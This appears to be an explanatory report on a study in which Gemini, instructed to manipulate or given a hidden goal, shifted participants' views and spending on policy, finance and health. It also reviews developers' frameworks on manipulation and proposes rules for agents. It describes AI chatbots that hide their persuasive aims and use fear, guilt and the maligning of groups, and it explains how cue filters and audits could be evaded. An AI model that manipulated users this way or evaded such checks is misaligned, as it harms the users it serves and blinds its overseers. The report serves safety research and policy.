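Participants who started neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance toward the model's end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. In each cell below, the first odds ratio is for the version instructed to manipulate and the second is for the version with only a hidden goal.

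| Odds ratio compared with the cards | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards. The highest odds ratio, 4.76, comes from a comparison in which 316 of 644 people (49 percent) strengthened their view of an investment, compared with 99 of the 588 who read the cards (17 percent). The effect was therefore about three times as common, even though the odds ratio is nearly five.

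Both versions of Gemini beat the cards on six of the eight policy and finance measures. On the other two, donating to a policy group and asking for financial advice, the differences could be due to chance. The two versions did about equally well on five of the six. Instructions to manipulate made a significant difference only in strengthening people's view of an investment.

The results for health were weaker and mixed. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini got more people to change sides than the cards did. When given only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Neither version had a detectable effect on what people did. Participants rated the version with only a hidden goal 2.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on health, compared with 3.90 on finance and 4.25 on policy. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it repetitive and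 less engaging.

Differences between the cards explain part of the gap between subjects. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini strengthened the views of 59 percent of the eligible participants in health, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance. Finance has the highest odds ratio despite the lowest rate because its cards strengthened the views of only 17 percent, compared with 58 percent in health. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. But the rate of changing sides was highest in finance (65 percent), so weak cards don't fully explain the high odds ratios there.

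No group chatted with an assistant that disclosed it was arguing for one side, so the study can't show how much of Gemini's advantage came from hiding its goal and how much from being able to answer questions, which cards can't do. But the hidden goal doesn't seem to have been obvious. In the policy task, participants rated the statement that the chatbot gave them "a balanced and objective perspective" at 3.70 out of 5 for the version with only a hidden goal and 3.50 for the other version, both above the midpoint.

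Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, they strengthened their views less often but were more willing to act or commit money. UK and US participants were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons in the paper's table (9 of 14 in its text). These results show that a finding from one country may not hold in another. But because the comparisons pool people who chatted with Gemini and people who read the cards, they don't show whether Gemini had a larger effect in India.

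### Why counting cues doesn't predict success

The researchers measured how often Gemini used manipulative cues in the policy task only. It used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appealing to fear, maligning a group and appealing to guilt. The instructions to manipulate hardly made Gemini more persuasive, however. About 49 percent of the people who could change sides did so, compared with 46 percent when Gemini had only the hidden goal, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

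Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. Resistance could also have caused the appeals to guilt, since a model might try them only after a participant has resisted its other arguments.

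Deciding what counts as a cue is also difficult. The language model that counted the cues was correct about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on borderline responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and slightly below zero with ordinary raters. The 30.3 and 8.8 percent figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two versions than as exact rates of manipulation.

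The results suggest that filters that look for manipulative language would work poorly. When Gemini had only a hidden goal, 91.2 percent of its responses contained no manipulative cue. If cues occurred independently, 63 percent of five-message conversations would contain none (0.912⁵), and even a perfect filter would let them through. A filter could also make a model more persuasive if it removed appeals to fear and guilt that were putting people off.

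Counting cues could still help an auditor find out what an operator told a chatbot to do. The researchers also simulated conversations, with a second model playing the participant. Gemini used cues in 64.5 percent of its responses when told to manipulate, 22.3 percent when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9 percent when told to help the participant decide. At those rates, 200 test responses would include about 45 with cues if the chatbot had a hidden goal and about 4 if it had been told to help. Such a test would be inexpensive enough for the audits that Zhan and colleagues recommend.

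An operator could defeat this test by telling the chatbot to avoid the cues. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot told to hide its persuasion still got more shoppers to choose promoted books than a neutral chatbot did. Comparing users' choices, as that experiment did, would expose a hidden aim even if every message looked harmless.

The researchers also count cues because, they argue, manipulation wrongs a person by undermining their ability to reason, whether or not it works. On this view, a developer should reduce the 30.3 percent even if doing so changed nobody's decisions.

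### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks from its most capable models. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests of models' ability to manipulate people, including some with human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)).

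As of April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to consistently and substantially change what they think and do in certain high-stakes situations, and if this is reasonably likely to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

The company tests a new model before its first release and sets an alert level below the threshold. If the model reaches the alert level, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to develop safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve the safety case before the model's release.

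Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change considerably. The threshold has no figures, so it's unclear whether an odds ratio of 4.76 in an investment exercise counts as a substantial change. The company may also consider rival models when it judges the remaining risk. By this reasoning, releasing a manipulative model adds less risk if a competitor already offers an equally manipulative one with weaker safeguards. That is true of any single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, none would have much reason to withhold a manipulative model.

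The threshold is in the misuse part of the framework, so it mainly covers people who would use a model to manipulate others. An agent that talks its own user into a bad payment would count only if this happened on a very large scale.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI took persuasion more seriously in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, removed it in April 2025. The company now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

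- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm
- tests can measure the relevant ability
- the harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm wasn't possible in the same form with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI writes that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, without going through them one by one, and that many of persuasion's risks need society-wide solutions. The case for removal is strongest on the fifth criterion, because a campaign to change public opinion takes time and opponents can answer it. The second criterion is a less convincing reason, because Google DeepMind has since shown that a developer can measure at least some of the relevant ability before release.

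A user who approves a payment or a deletion may suffer immediate and irreversible harm, but the harm is far too small to count as severe under the framework's criteria. The framework does address one form of social engineering under "long-range autonomy", which it lists as a subject for research and defines as the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including successful social engineering where necessary.

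OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for tracking: the company's Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

These measures apply to harms of any size, which is an advantage over a threshold that only a catastrophe would meet. But they don't commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before releasing it, or to delaying the release if the results are worrying.

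### The EU's code of practice

OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets a Californian law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI says it contributed to the code and endorsed it.

OpenAI's governance framework covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and mentions influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

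Relying on monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, because the danger depends on how many accounts someone runs and where they publish, which a test of the model alone can't show. Monitoring also covers real stakes and long relationships, whereas researchers can't ethically let an experiment do serious harm. But private persuasion is harder to monitor. When an agent talks its user into a purchase, the company sees a polite conversation that ends in agreement, much as it would if the advice had been good. Before release, a developer could run experiments to find out whether the agreement the model gets from users depends on a hidden goal.

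The code also requires developers who follow it to assess systemic risks and document the results in a report on each model. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will update a report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. OpenAI therefore can't drop harmful manipulation from these reports, as it did from its Preparedness Framework. But if regulators accept OpenAI's approach, a developer could satisfy this part of the code without measuring, before release, how manipulative its model is.

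According to the Gemini study, both the code and the AI Act's ban on manipulation define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The study's own tests use a broader definition, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

Other developers also test for manipulation in some form. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation, alongside those on weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024 and told Greenberg that it now tests new models on simulated romance scams. The scam test measures whether Claude goes along with a fraud, not how many people it could persuade, so the result isn't comparable with Google DeepMind's.

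### Tests and rules for agents

The Gemini study comes close to testing what an agent might do to its own user, because participants thought they were trying out an investment platform or a health service. They could commit money, but they never reviewed an action the model proposed to take for them, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants revealed personal information. Zhan and colleagues measured disclosure in a university trial with older models, but the trial isn't part of any developer's routine testing.

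A developer could easily extend such a study to measure whether users approve an agent's harmful requests. Suppose users refuse 60 percent of these requests when the agent only describes them, and 50 percent when it argues for them. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group, each judging one harmful request, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. Google DeepMind's study had more than 1,000 people per group in each subject area.

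Testing over a longer period is harder. Participants in the Gemini study had one conversation, whereas people may use the same assistant for months while it remembers what they have told it. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues shows that a longer test is feasible, although it finished with only 22 participants. A developer could test its own assistant for four weeks and compare how often people approve the same doubtful request in the first week and the fourth. An increase would be reasonable for ordinary requests if it happened only because the assistant had been reliable, but for harmful requests it would be a sign of over-reliance.

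Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's governance framework limits how an agent may argue for its own request. Anthropic sets such a limit when the reviewer is a model, by removing Claude Code's comments before the automated reviewer sees a command. Human reviewers usually get the agent's full case. A comparable rule for human reviewers could let an agent give its reasons once, separately from the facts of the action, and forbid it to argue further after a refusal. The rule could also forbid the agent to mention a deadline that it can't link to a source.

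Such rules have an advantage over a filter for manipulative language, because software doesn't have to judge an agent's tone to check whether it repeated a request or gave a source. But a rule against repeated requests would sometimes block useful warnings. If a user's refusal creates a real danger, such as letting an insurance policy lapse, the agent should be able to warn them again. The rule could allow a second message if it contains a new fact.

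Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI collects possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, investigates them, and reports them to the authorities when a law requires it. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of the company's thresholds and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Neither company's document describes a way to count cases in which an agent persuaded its user to approve something harmful, and most such cases would be too small to report under rules meant for catastrophes.

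Such cases are also easy to miss, since the logs record only that the user agreed, and a user who feels foolish may not complain. British banks can count authorised payment fraud partly because victims have to report it to get their money back. Users of an agent would have a similar reason to report losses if its developer refunded those caused by the agent's false statements. For each case, the developer would need to keep the request, what the agent had said beforehand, and what the action did, because without the earlier conversation an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had persuaded the user or the user had been careless.
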